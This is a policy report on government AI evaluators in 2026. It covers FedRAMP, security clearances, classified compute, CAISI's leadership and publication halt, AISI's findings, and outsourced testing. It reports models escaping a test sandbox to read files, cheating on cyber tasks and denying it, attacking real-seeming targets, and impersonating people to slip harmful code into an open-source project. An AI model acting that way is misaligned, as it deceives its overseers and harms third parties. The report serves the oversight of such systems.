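The larger reform is 20x, a new route that GSA announced in March 2025. Companies don't need a sponsor, and they demonstrate security through measurements, many of them automated, instead of long written descriptions. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened the route to all providers over the summer and set June 11, 2027, as the last day for new Rev5 applications. At the start of November, the AI search company Perplexity became the first to earn a full certification in Class C, roughly the old moderate level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up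 steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). ChatGPT already had a pilot certification in that class, and an Anthropic product was among nearly 100 that had begun the process.

The reform hasn't yet reached the most sensitive unclassified work. No service has a 20x certification in Class D, the old high level, and FedRAMP published proposed requirements for one Class D pilot only in mid-October, according to its changelog (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP also named hiring as the biggest risk to its plans. It entered fiscal 2026 with nearly ten unfilled permanent jobs and a federal hiring freeze.

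A newer procedure lets companies notify their government customers of a significant change to an approved service instead of getting permission in advance. This reform is less conspicuous but may matter more for AI, because developers replace their models every few months. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in 2023 that getting permission took four to 12 months. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to agencies in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorized. The models had launched broadly only weeks earlier. If officials had treated each new model as a significant change under the old rules, agencies might have received GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had replaced it.

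Kelley also noted that one of these models had recently been involved in an autonomous cyberattack. This is consistent with the authorization, because FedRAMP checks how well a service protects government data. It doesn't check what the model can do, so a FedRAMP certificate can't replace an evaluation.

The program has sometimes made evaluation harder. FedRAMP says its old requirements pushed companies to build separate government editions of their products, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. An evaluator limited to the government edition would be testing a product that the public and most attackers never use.

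### Clearing people

A security clearance is a finding that a person may see classified information. American clearances have three levels: confidential, secret and top secret. The most sensitive intelligence requires further approval, and the Department of Energy grants its own clearances for nuclear weapons data. An agency must sponsor each candidate, usually after a conditional job offer, and the candidate fills in a long form about their homes, jobs, debts and foreign contacts. Investigators check the records and, for top secret, interview people who know the candidate. An official then weighs the results. Cleared employees still need a work reason to see any particular piece of classified information.

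In 2004, Congress set a target of deciding at least 90% of clearance applications within an average of 60 days. The government fell far behind this target in the following decade. OPM, which then ran most investigations, dropped its largest contractor in 2014, after a cyberattack on the company and accusations that it had faked reviews of its own work. The backlog grew from about 190,000 investigations that summer to around 725,000 in the spring of 2018, by which time a new top secret clearance commonly took more than a year. GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programs in January 2018.

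Officials had cut the backlog to about 200,000 by early 2020. They hired investigators, let them do some interviews by phone or video, and sent teams to places where many candidates worked. In October 2019, the work moved to a Pentagon agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The government also stopped reinvestigating many employees every five or ten years and began checking their criminal and financial records continuously. Part of the drop in the backlog therefore came from canceled reinvestigations rather than completed ones. The change was probably still worthwhile, because a continuous check can pick up an arrest within days.

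The queue was back to nearly 300,000 cases in 2024, and in early 2025 an average top secret clearance took about eight months, more than twice the average federal hiring time. An evaluator therefore has to sponsor its experts for clearance well before it has classified work for them.

Agencies can get cleared people faster by granting interim clearances while an investigation continues, or by accepting a clearance that another agency has granted. CAISI can also borrow specialists who have one. This works better for nuclear physicists, many of whom already work in the national laboratories, than for engineers who build AI agents, few of whom have ever needed a clearance.

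American clearances, like most federal jobs, are normally open only to citizens, which also limits whom CAISSI can tell about classified results. Mahmood says most staff at AI developers are foreign nationals. If that is roughly right, the engineers best able to fix a dangerous model may not be allowed to read the classified report on it.

Britain is less strict about nationality but usually requires years of residence. Its Counter Terrorism Check (CTC) is for people whose work brings them close to possible terrorist targets or to information useful to terrorists, and it doesn't allow regular access to secret material. Security Check (SC) clearance allows regular access to secret material and supervised access to some top secret material. Developed Vetting (DV) is for people who need frequent, unsupervised access to top secret material, and it involves a long personal interview and a close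 look at the candidate's finances. According to AISI's *Careers* page, CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and DV at least ten.

If a researcher left a company in San Francisco to join AISI, her nationality would rarely stop AISI from hiring her, but she would usually have to wait two years for SC and ten for DV. AISI is only three years old. It avoids much of the problem by not requiring vetting for every job, which is possible because most of its tests don't use state secrets. As a result, some of the people who understand the models best can't see the government's most sensitive information about threats.

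British vetting has also had delays. In January 2023, the National Audit Office reported that UK Security Vetting, which does most of the checks, had been missing its targets for speed. For a researcher from abroad, a slow check adds months to the years of residence already required.

### Why some tests can't run on an ordinary cloud

People with clearances still need an approved room to work on classified information. American officials accredit a room for top secret intelligence only after checking its walls, locks, alarms and protection against eavesdropping, and people leave their phones outside. Its computers connect to separate government networks, not to the public internet. FedRAMP can't approve services for these networks because the law that established it, quoted in FedRAMP's *Timeline*, covers only services that "process unclassified information." Amazon and Microsoft run separate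 clouds for classified work under other rules.

These rules affect AI tests that cover nuclear weapons, for example. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. If an evaluator asks a model to correct a flaw in a design, the question reveals the flaw and the marking guide gives the solution, so both are secret, as is any correct answer from the model. On a developer's ordinary servers, the questions and answers would be stored in logs that uncleared engineers can read.

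So the evaluator has to bring the model into a classified environment or ask easier questions that reveal no secrets. In 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration tested Anthropic's Claude in a top secret setting. They later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that let its technical staff use it. The company used the list to build a filter for nuclear questions, without the government having to share the secrets behind it.

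Biology is less clear-cut because most dangerous knowledge about pathogens is in published papers. An evaluator can write a useful test from those papers and run it on an ordinary cloud service. Governments more often keep secret their judgment of which steps cause real weapons programs to fail, and a test built around those steps would reveal that judgment.

Classified testing also slows daily work. Engineers can bring software in only through a controlled transfer, so repairing a broken scaffold may take days instead of minutes. A drive that has held classified data usually has to stay in the facility or be destroyed, so a developer that lends its weights shouldn't expect to get the drive back. CAISI's May 2026 agreements cover classified testing. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) said that the models would be tested in classified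 environments, while The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* said only that the agreements allow it. For any such test, CAISI needs a classified computer large enough to run the model.

### A cluster that could hold model weights

FAS proposed building such a computer in its plan for an expanded center. The memo repeats other researchers' estimate that a cluster for evaluating frontier models needs only 128 to 512 advanced AI chips. Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. The estimate is plausible for tests, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on two servers of eight H100 chips each, with some room to spare. The smaller cluster could run eight copies at once and the larger one 32.

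The chips are a small part of the cost. At $2.50 an hour each, renting 128 of them for a year would cost $2.8 million and renting 512 would cost $11.2 million, compared with a setup budget of at least $155 million for the whole center. The cluster is expensive and slow to build because it must withstand attacks by other states.

FAS uses the five security levels for protecting model weights set out by RAND, a research organization. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. Level 5, or SL-5, should stop the most capable states even when stealing a particular model is among their top priorities. FAS wants an SL-5 core with no connection to outside networks, and a second pool of less protected computers, run with the Department of Energy, for tests that don't need SL-5 security.

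The argument for so much protection is that some evaluations require model weights, and an evaluator that holds them becomes a target for theft. An evaluator holding weights from several developers would be a more attractive target than any one of those developers. Storing nuclear test questions on the same machines would give spies another reason to break in. FAS warns that unless CAISSI has a secure enough cluster, it couldn't host models without "unacceptable risks of model theft," which would severely limit what it could evaluate.

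That warning is probably too strong for closed models in general. The memo itself cites a consulting firm, Gladstone AI, which found that neither existing data centers nor the AI companies are secure enough to stop a determined state. If so, the weights are already at risk. A government copy on machines as secure as the developer's would increase that risk by adding a second target, but it wouldn't create it. An evaluator could also avoid holding a copy by working on the developer's servers through a controlled interface.

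The warning applies much more strongly when a test combines closed weights with state secrets. The developer can't see the questions and the government can't see the model unless the questions and the model are in one place that both sides trust. Open-weight models need less protection, but nuclear questions are just as secret when put to an open model.

An FAS memo proposed borrowing classified computers from the Department of Energy's laboratories in the first six months and beginning construction after 12 to 18 months. It says that security at this level needs new research as well as construction.

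### Too few classified chips

Borrowing may be difficult, because other agencies are short of classified AI computing too. Mahmood gives the example of US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East and obtained 28 H100 chips for classified work in 2025. Its chief data officer said that nobody else he knew of in the Defense Department had as much computing power on classified networks. Those 28 chips could hold two copies of the trillion-parameter model. The smallest cluster in the FAS memo is more than four times as large, and commercial data centers built that year had tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

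One official's boast doesn't establish how much computing the intelligence agencies own, and they don't publish the total. But the shortage has affected their choice of models, and it was one reason the NSA kept Mythos. In 2026, the New York Times reported a $9 billion request for AI computing for the intelligence agencies and $800 million in reprogrammed funds, which is money moved from one approved purpose to another. The request is 900 times CAISI's appropriation for the year.

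Mahmood wants the Energy and Defense departments to lead construction of data centers with at least 100,000 H100s or their equivalent, approved for top secret intelligence, perhaps within 18 months. The centers would run and adapt models for soldiers and analysts. An evaluator needs less than 1% of that capacity, so reserving a share would leave the other users with almost as much as before. Without a reserved share, evaluators working to a release date have to compete with military operations for the same machines and will usually lose.

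### Why CISA waited for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and gave it to more than 40 organizations so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. CISA wasn't one of them, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, as Axios reported. It looked as if security rules were keeping the model from the people who needed it most, and IFP cited CISA's lack of access as a sign that the government was unprepared.

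Other agencies were also waiting for access to Mythos. In mid-April, the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, told Cabinet departments that the White House budget office was setting up protections so that they could begin to use it, but he gave no date, according to a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald. An official then said that the office's work was "not giving access to anything to agencies," according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). On April 28, Barbaccia said that no federal agency had deployed the model, according to CyberScoop (2026). That is hard to reconcile with reports that the NSA was already using it, unless he meant only civilian agencies or didn't count trials.

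The best account of the delay, Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), drew on five people familiar with the matter and doesn't mention ATOs, FedRAMP or clearances. One person said the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had imposed a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and left agency technology chiefs "arbitrarily blocked." Another said there had been no communication at all. Anthropic eventually held its own briefings for the technology chiefs in early May.

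These sources were anonymous, and some had an obvious interest in blaming another office. A fourth person said that the cyber director's office had in some cases lobbied for wider access, and that the model was no "magical silver bullet" because agencies would still have to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it. But the sources who complained were describing a decision that nobody had made, which faster paperwork would not fix.

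CISA's wait for Mythos ended in June. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reported a plan for CISA to scan other agencies' networks with the model, and a White House official called access "imminent." About a week later, Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that CISA had access, roughly two months after the launch. The White House still hadn't set clear limits on the agency's use of it.

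CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos in April while CISA waited for access. An evaluator can test a model on an isolated network with simulated targets, where a mistake harms nobody. CISA would use it on real government systems, and the results would be a list of ways to break into them. An official therefore has good reason to ask where that list will be stored before approving CISA's request, and much less reason to delay CAISI's.

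### What the rules protect, and what secrecy costs

The strongest evidence for strict authorization is the data breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which used to run the clearance system. In 2015, OPM discovered that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people, including the forms on which clearance applicants list their debts, relatives and foreign friends. In November 2014, OPM's inspector general had reported that 11 of the agency's major systems were operating without a valid authorization.

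The hackers used a contractor's stolen password, and OPM hadn't made two-factor login compulsory for everyone. A valid signature wouldn't have kept them out, but the authorization procedure is meant to bring such weaknesses to the attention of an official who must fix them or accept the blame. An evaluator would hold unreleased models, attack tools and lists of unrepaired flaws, and a theft on the scale of OPM's would probably end the evaluator's voluntary agreements with developers.

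Most of the delay comes from starting late, so an evaluator can avoid it by getting its test network authorized, its staff cleared and its classified room accredited before any particular model exists. Only small steps, such as approving the transfer of a new model, have to wait for the model. This preparation takes money and staff in quiet periods, and a center with CAISI's budget has little of either to spare.

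Secrecy also means that fewer people can find mistakes, a problem that preparation doesn't remove. Outside researchers often notice errors in published tests, such as a token budget that was too small, because they can rerun them, but nobody without a clearance can rerun a classified test. The developer may dispute a finding without being able to read the questions, and a foreign partner such as AISI may receive a conclusion without the transcripts. Under the June executive order, these limits apply to the cyber benchmark that determines which models the government reviews.

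Governments can get some outside criticism of classified work. Since the Cold War, the United States has used JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, to review secret military and nuclear work. A similar panel could read an evaluator's transcripts and say publicly whether it trusted the results. The evaluator could also publish the token budget, the number of attempts and the type of scaffold. These details would let outsiders spot a weak test while revealing little about the questions.

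A third option is to build a public version of each secret test and run both on the same models. If both rank the models in the same order and flag the same ones as dangerous, outsiders can use the public version to check new results. If the results differ, cleared staff at least know that the public test is missing something. Writing every test twice is expensive, but the public version needs no accredited room, and the evaluator's engineers can work on it while they wait for clearances.

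## Whether money is the main constraint: the American, British and European bodies compared

Higher salaries, larger token budgets and early security approvals all cost money. The usual case for giving CAISI more of it is that credible tests require compute, staff and access, and some government evaluators have too little of these. According to this argument, the shortage makes their tests less credible or leads officials and companies to use them less, and more money would solve the problem.

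The first two steps are sound, at least for CAISI, whose appropriation is about an eighth of AISI's budget. The third assumes that credibility and use go together, but a test can be accurate without being expensive, and officials can ignore even an expensive one. The fourth assumes that an underfunded evaluator's troubles come from underfunding. Events in 2026 offer a rough check on the third and fourth steps, because the three main evaluators have different strengths. AISI has money and support from ministers but no legal power. The European AI Office has legal power but buys much of its testing expertise from outside. CAISI has little money and no legal power, and its standing in Washington changed several times that year.

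### CAISSI's directors and its reports

In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, and did not mention money. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), which does not mention money either, gives a milder version in which Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead.

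Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned on July 20. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026), but a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. If so, CAISI had only a temporary director in June, when the government restricted one company's models and delayed another's. The department expected to name a new director within weeks but hadn't done so by early November.

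About a week after Trump signed the June executive order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out the order. CAISI was to keep testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, a dispute over who should do the testing rather than over funding.

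CAISSI still published assessments of two Chinese models after the June instruction, which suggests that the halt mainly affected reviews of American models. It finished assessing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on July 8 and published the findings. Later that month, CAISSI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 and reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

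Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in these models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study both and publish the results "as appropriate." Republican Senator Ted Budd had already asked in a letter for publication to resume, arguing that CAISI's findings on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

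The GLM-5.2 assessment is also evidence that a poorer evaluator's tests can be as credible as a richer one's. CAISSI completed it 22 days after the model's release and judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months before GLM-5.2. That gap is consistent with the lag that AISI, which has far more money, found for the same model. However, this kind of test was fairly easy for a small center because it only required comparing an open-weight model with others on existing tasks. Finding unknown flaws in a closed model's safeguards takes more people and the developer's cooperation.

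### Who made the June decisions

The export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market on June 12 began with a warning from Amazon, not from a government evaluator. Amazon's researchers had found that Fable 5 could do something alarming, and the company told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. As Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* pointed out, Bessent doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Lutnick signed the letter that imposed the controls.

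CAISSI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on its abilities. But Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which it attributed to a "war of influence" among people close to the president. It also said CAISSI played a peripheral part in delaying and then approving OpenAI's GPT-5.6. No law requires anyone in government or at the companies to listen to the center.

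An evaluator could have answered the central question in the dispute. Anthropic said that other models, including some open ones, could do what Amazon's researchers had found. A reporter told PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report partly agreed and thought the government had overreacted. To check this, an evaluator would give several models the same tasks and compare the results. In the worked example in the compute section, 780 attempts with the smaller token budget cost about $1,800 per model, so even CAISSI could have paid for a quick comparison. The officials who made the decision either didn't ask for a comparison or didn't treat the result as decisive.

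Poor personal relations also played a part, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A White House official complained that Anthropic couldn't communicate effectively, while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. After the controls took effect, Fall held technical meetings in Washington, but Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were the ones who pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

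With more funding, CAISSI might still have changed events by finding the problem before Amazon did and giving officials a measured account of the risk before anyone was alarmed. This is the best argument in this episode for more funding, but it is speculative because the results of CAISSI's own test aren't public. If CAISSI did find the same behavior and nobody acted until Amazon called, more testers wouldn't have helped.

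### Reporting to the White House

Reuters reported that the three senior officials whom the administration planned to move out of CAISSI in October would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage CAISSI. If Cairncross accepted promptly, he was helping to run the center when he told it to stop publishing.

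In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), cited two former officials who said that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that political officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though the Associated Press, which reported the concern, did not say this had happened. The risk is real because the White House also negotiates with these companies and wants American AI to succeed, and no law protects the evaluation staff's work. Even an evaluator that is independent of the developers may depend on officials who have their own reasons to want a particular answer.

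Others expect the move to give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown why the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. June's events support the official's view, since White House aides and Cabinet members made the important decisions while CAISSI's experts had little say.

AISI's experience suggests that an evaluator can be close to political power and still keep publishing. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in July the government moved the institute into the Cabinet Office. AISI has continued to publish findings that were probably unwelcome to developers. CAISI's move looks worse because one of the officials who now receive its reports had ordered it to stop publishing. If CAISI resumed regular publication, including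 on American models, the optimistic reading of its move would become much more plausible.

### What AISI's findings changed

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they and outside testers examined a model before release. In July 2026, Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI but none attributed to CAISI.

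Anthropic's newer cards are less clear about who tested the models. The Claude Opus 5 card credits AISI with testing the model on simulated networks, but the September card for Mythos 5.1 says only that "a partner" saw the model exploit a flaw in its sealed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic didn't give AISI that model before launch, so the partner was probably someone else.

AISI's work has also led to changes. Government researchers' findings from early access to Anthropic's models informed changes to the company's defenses, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI also contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defense agency. The Decoder reported that the agency issued international warnings after AISI measured a jump in hacking ability in April, though the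 agency may have had other reasons.

Money helps explain this record, because finding unexpected behavior takes many runs and people to read them. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in one AISI study had cheated on cyber tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. In August, AISI reported 19 unauthorized actions in ten of 122 cyber test runs, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19. In one run, the agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a genuine open-source project, and made up identities to win over its maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the provider's cyber safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

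AISI then tried to find out why it had happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and examined the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team found similar behavior in other companies' models. Few evaluators could follow up a surprising result this way, because it required spare researchers as well as tokens. A center that had resources only for its scheduled tests would have had to report the incident without investigating its cause.

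### Money didn't secure AISI's access

On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times said that no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organizations did get access. If these included CAISI, it had better access than AISI despite having an eighth of the budget. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies were expected to withhold new models from AISI, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

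Anthropic didn't explain its September 1 decision. British officials suspected that American companies were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute predicted that this would continue and called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious."

The July incident is another possible reason. After it, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring, so it may have been unwilling to hand over a successor to the model that had misbehaved. But that wouldn't easily explain why American organizations got access. Secrecy about a powerful model isn't a sufficient explanation either, because Ticong notes that AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic limited that model to selected American organizations too.

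None of these explanations involves AISI's budget. The institute had the staff and tokens to test Mythos 5.1, and only days before the Financial Times report it had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its lack of legal power mattered much more. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth."

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. That would be a large improvement, although the company warned that the simulation doesn't predict real-world behavior. Because AISI had lost access, it couldn't check the improvement before launch, even though it knew the earlier problem better than almost anyone outside Anthropic.

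### Legal power in the European Union

The AI Office has the legal power that AISI lacked in September. It used that power in its August requests for information to demand documents, before it had a public record of test results like AISI's.

The Office may be asking for documents first because it has too few testers, in which case money would be a tighter constraint in Brussels than in London. But this would also be normal for a well-staffed office, because it is a sensible order of work and the powers are only four months old. There will be better evidence when a company gives an inadequate answer and the Office has to decide whether to demand the model itself.

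Other EU bodies still have to negotiate for access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. ENISA can't use the AI Office's powers, so its wait doesn't prove that those powers are weak.

American policy could limit them, though. The June export controls cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to The Next Web. If the United States forbade a company to share a model abroad, the company would have to break American law, risk a European fine or withdraw the model from Europe. A larger testing budget in Brussels wouldn't remove that choice.

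### Limits of the comparison

Three cases can't separate the effect of money from that of political support, because governments tend to fund the bodies they value. AISI's budget may have paid for good findings that earned it influence, as Geoffrey Irving's account of its growing freedom suggests. Ministers' early support may equally have led to both the budget and the influence. The three bodies also differ in age, purpose and distance from the leading developers, any of which could partly explain the difference in results.

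Comparing evaluators by their published findings favors those that publish more of their work. The public can't tell how many of CAISSI's evaluations found something serious. If a classified test led an agency to protect a power grid, outsiders would probably never hear of it. CAISSI's record since June looks especially thin because officials told it to stop publishing, which makes it harder to judge whether its work has declined.

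System cards have a different bias, because developers write them. A company can leave out a finding, describe its source only as a partner, or credit an evaluator it wants to please. CAISI may also have preferred not to be named. Transformer's comparison is still useful because two competing companies showed the same pattern, but it can't establish that CAISI found nothing.

### Which failures money would have prevented

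| Failure | Would more money have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Burns's removal and the long vacancy | No |
| The halt to CAISSI's published reports | No |
| CAISSI's small part in the June decisions | Probably not |
| No credited CAISSI findings in the July system cards | Quite possibly |
| AISI's missed test of Mythos 5.1 | No |
| The AI Office's slower start on testing | Possibly, but its powers are new |

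More money would most clearly have improved the tests themselves. With AISI's budget, CAISI could have put more people on each closed model and investigated strange results instead of only recording them. It would probably have found more flaws, and companies might have credited some of them. These would be serious gains for anyone who relies on the tests, and political favor could not replace them.

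The failures that attracted the most attention in 2026 had causes other than money. With $84 million, the center would still have lost Burns, and Cairncross could have stopped its reports just as easily. A larger budget might also have made officials more eager to control the center. The fourth step of the argument is therefore wrong as a general claim, but a weaker version is right. More money would improve an evaluator's findings, and better findings are somewhat more likely to persuade people.

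Some of the remaining problems would be cheap to fix. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would establish CAISSI in law, which would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center. Transformer reports that the bill also calls for a study of moving CAISSI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed putting it in another department because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth can conflict with safety testing. Legal status alone wouldn't stop a president from replacing the director or require officials to read a report. Congress could address the June failures more directly by requiring CAISSI to publish unclassified results by a fixed deadline and requiring Commerce to obtain CAISSI's written assessment before restricting a model.

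Such duties would also expose a shortage of staff. If Commerce had to wait for CAISI's assessment before acting, a center with a few dozen people might have to choose between delaying an urgent decision and giving officials the result of a quick benchmark run. Congress would then need to pay for enough testers to do a proper assessment.

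## Alternatives to building all the capacity in government

If Congress doesn't want to build a large team of public testers, it could give the work to outsiders or make the AI industry pay for it. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs, is a privately run laboratory that works for a sponsoring agency under a long-term agreement. Licensed auditors are private organizations that the government approves and AI companies hire. Under delegation, a company's own employees run the tests under a public agency's supervision, as in aircraft certification. With industry fees, the testers stay in government but AI companies pay for their work, just as drug companies pay for much of the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

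| Arrangement | Limits it escapes | Limits it keeps | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC | Federal pay scale, competition for each task | Clearances, yearly budgets | The laboratory depends on its sponsor for most of its work |
| Licensed auditors | Pay, purchasing, yearly budgets | Clearances | The auditor's customer is the company it judges |
| Company staff under supervision | Pay, purchasing, most of the budget | Clearances | The testers' employer wants to release the model |
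| Industry fees for public staff | Yearly budgets, at least partly | Clearances, purchasing, and pay unless the law changes it | The companies that pay bargain over deadlines and priorities |

Anyone who handles secret test questions needs a clearance, whoever employs them. Some FFRDCs have an advantage because they already have cleared staff and secure rooms.

### A privately run government laboratory

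FFRDC employees aren't civil servants, so the federal pay scale and the citizenship rules for federal jobs don't apply to them. The government reimburses contractors for each employee's pay up to a yearly limit, which was above $600,000 in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC to use this flexibility. It says new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the cap on most federal salaries, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. At the 2026 cap, those multiples are about $390,000 and nearly $1 million. A laboratory could therefore match a company's offer to a new PhD, but not to a senior researcher.

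In practice, FFRDCs may pay much less than the limit. The proposal's model for a full-sized laboratory is Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person for salaries, benefits, buildings and equipment, or about half of what IFP expects a CAISSI employee to cost. A new AI laboratory could pay more, but it would need a larger budget per person. FAS also expects researchers to come for the freedom to publish, and points out that some have left companies for universities despite drastic pay cuts. AISI's hiring record suggests this expectation is realistic.

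FAS proposes a cheaper version with dozens of staff for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. In either case, Commerce would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, get a White House review and choose an organization to run the laboratory. Commerce took 17 months to get from the first notice to the final contract for its existing cybersecurity FFRDC. At AISI's estimated pace, the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete would grow about 12-fold over 17 months.

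An FFRDC would also depend on yearly budgets, because its sponsor pays it from appropriations. In February 2024, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory laid off about 530 people, or 8% of its workforce, while NASA waited for Congress to settle the budget for a Mars mission.

A second FAS proposal would avoid the startup delay by using laboratories that already work for the Pentagon, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the MITRE National Security Engineering Center. These laboratories would test models against the classified cyber benchmark created under the June executive order. For each standard, they would report that a model exceeded the threshold, that it didn't, or that the result was undetermined. The "undetermined" option lets testers avoid treating a failed run as proof that a model lacks a capability. The NSA director would still make the final decision.

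The full proposal, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), suggests a budget of $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The laboratories would do 15 to 30 evaluations a year, at roughly $1.3 million to $1.7 million each. That amount would easily cover the tokens for an evaluation, since one cyber test with thorough elicitation cost about $220,000 in the earlier worked example. The work would take an estimated 38 to 58 staff-years. Congress limits the Pentagon to 6,053 staff-years of FFRDC work a year, so the evaluations would use at most 1% of that limit, but the time might have to come from other defense projects.

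FAS argues that these laboratories have no stake in the result because AI developers don't fund them. But the Pentagon sponsors them, and a laboratory that depended on it for its next contract would have a reason to avoid findings that embarrassed the department. The Pentagon is also the NSA's parent department, and it is in a legal dispute with Anthropic and bars Claude from defense work. FAS accepts that the separation is imperfect but considers it better than letting the NSA check models against a standard the agency helped write.

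### Licensed auditors

The most detailed American plan for private auditors is a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (2026). *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have CAISSI license "independent verification organizations" to audit large frontier developers. A developer would qualify if it had trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that.

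The auditor would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report any material limit on that access. It would assess whether the company followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough to control catastrophic risks. CAISSI's director would receive the report and could order extra audits and refer violations to the attorney general. The draft leaves the minimum requirements for an audit to later regulations, so it doesn't settle how much model testing an auditor would have to do.

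Transformer points out that companies wouldn't have to follow their auditors' recommendations. But they would have to tell CAISSI how they had responded, and attach the auditor's signed opinion on whether the response was enough. A company could still release a model after a bad report, but it would find it hard to claim that it hadn't been warned.

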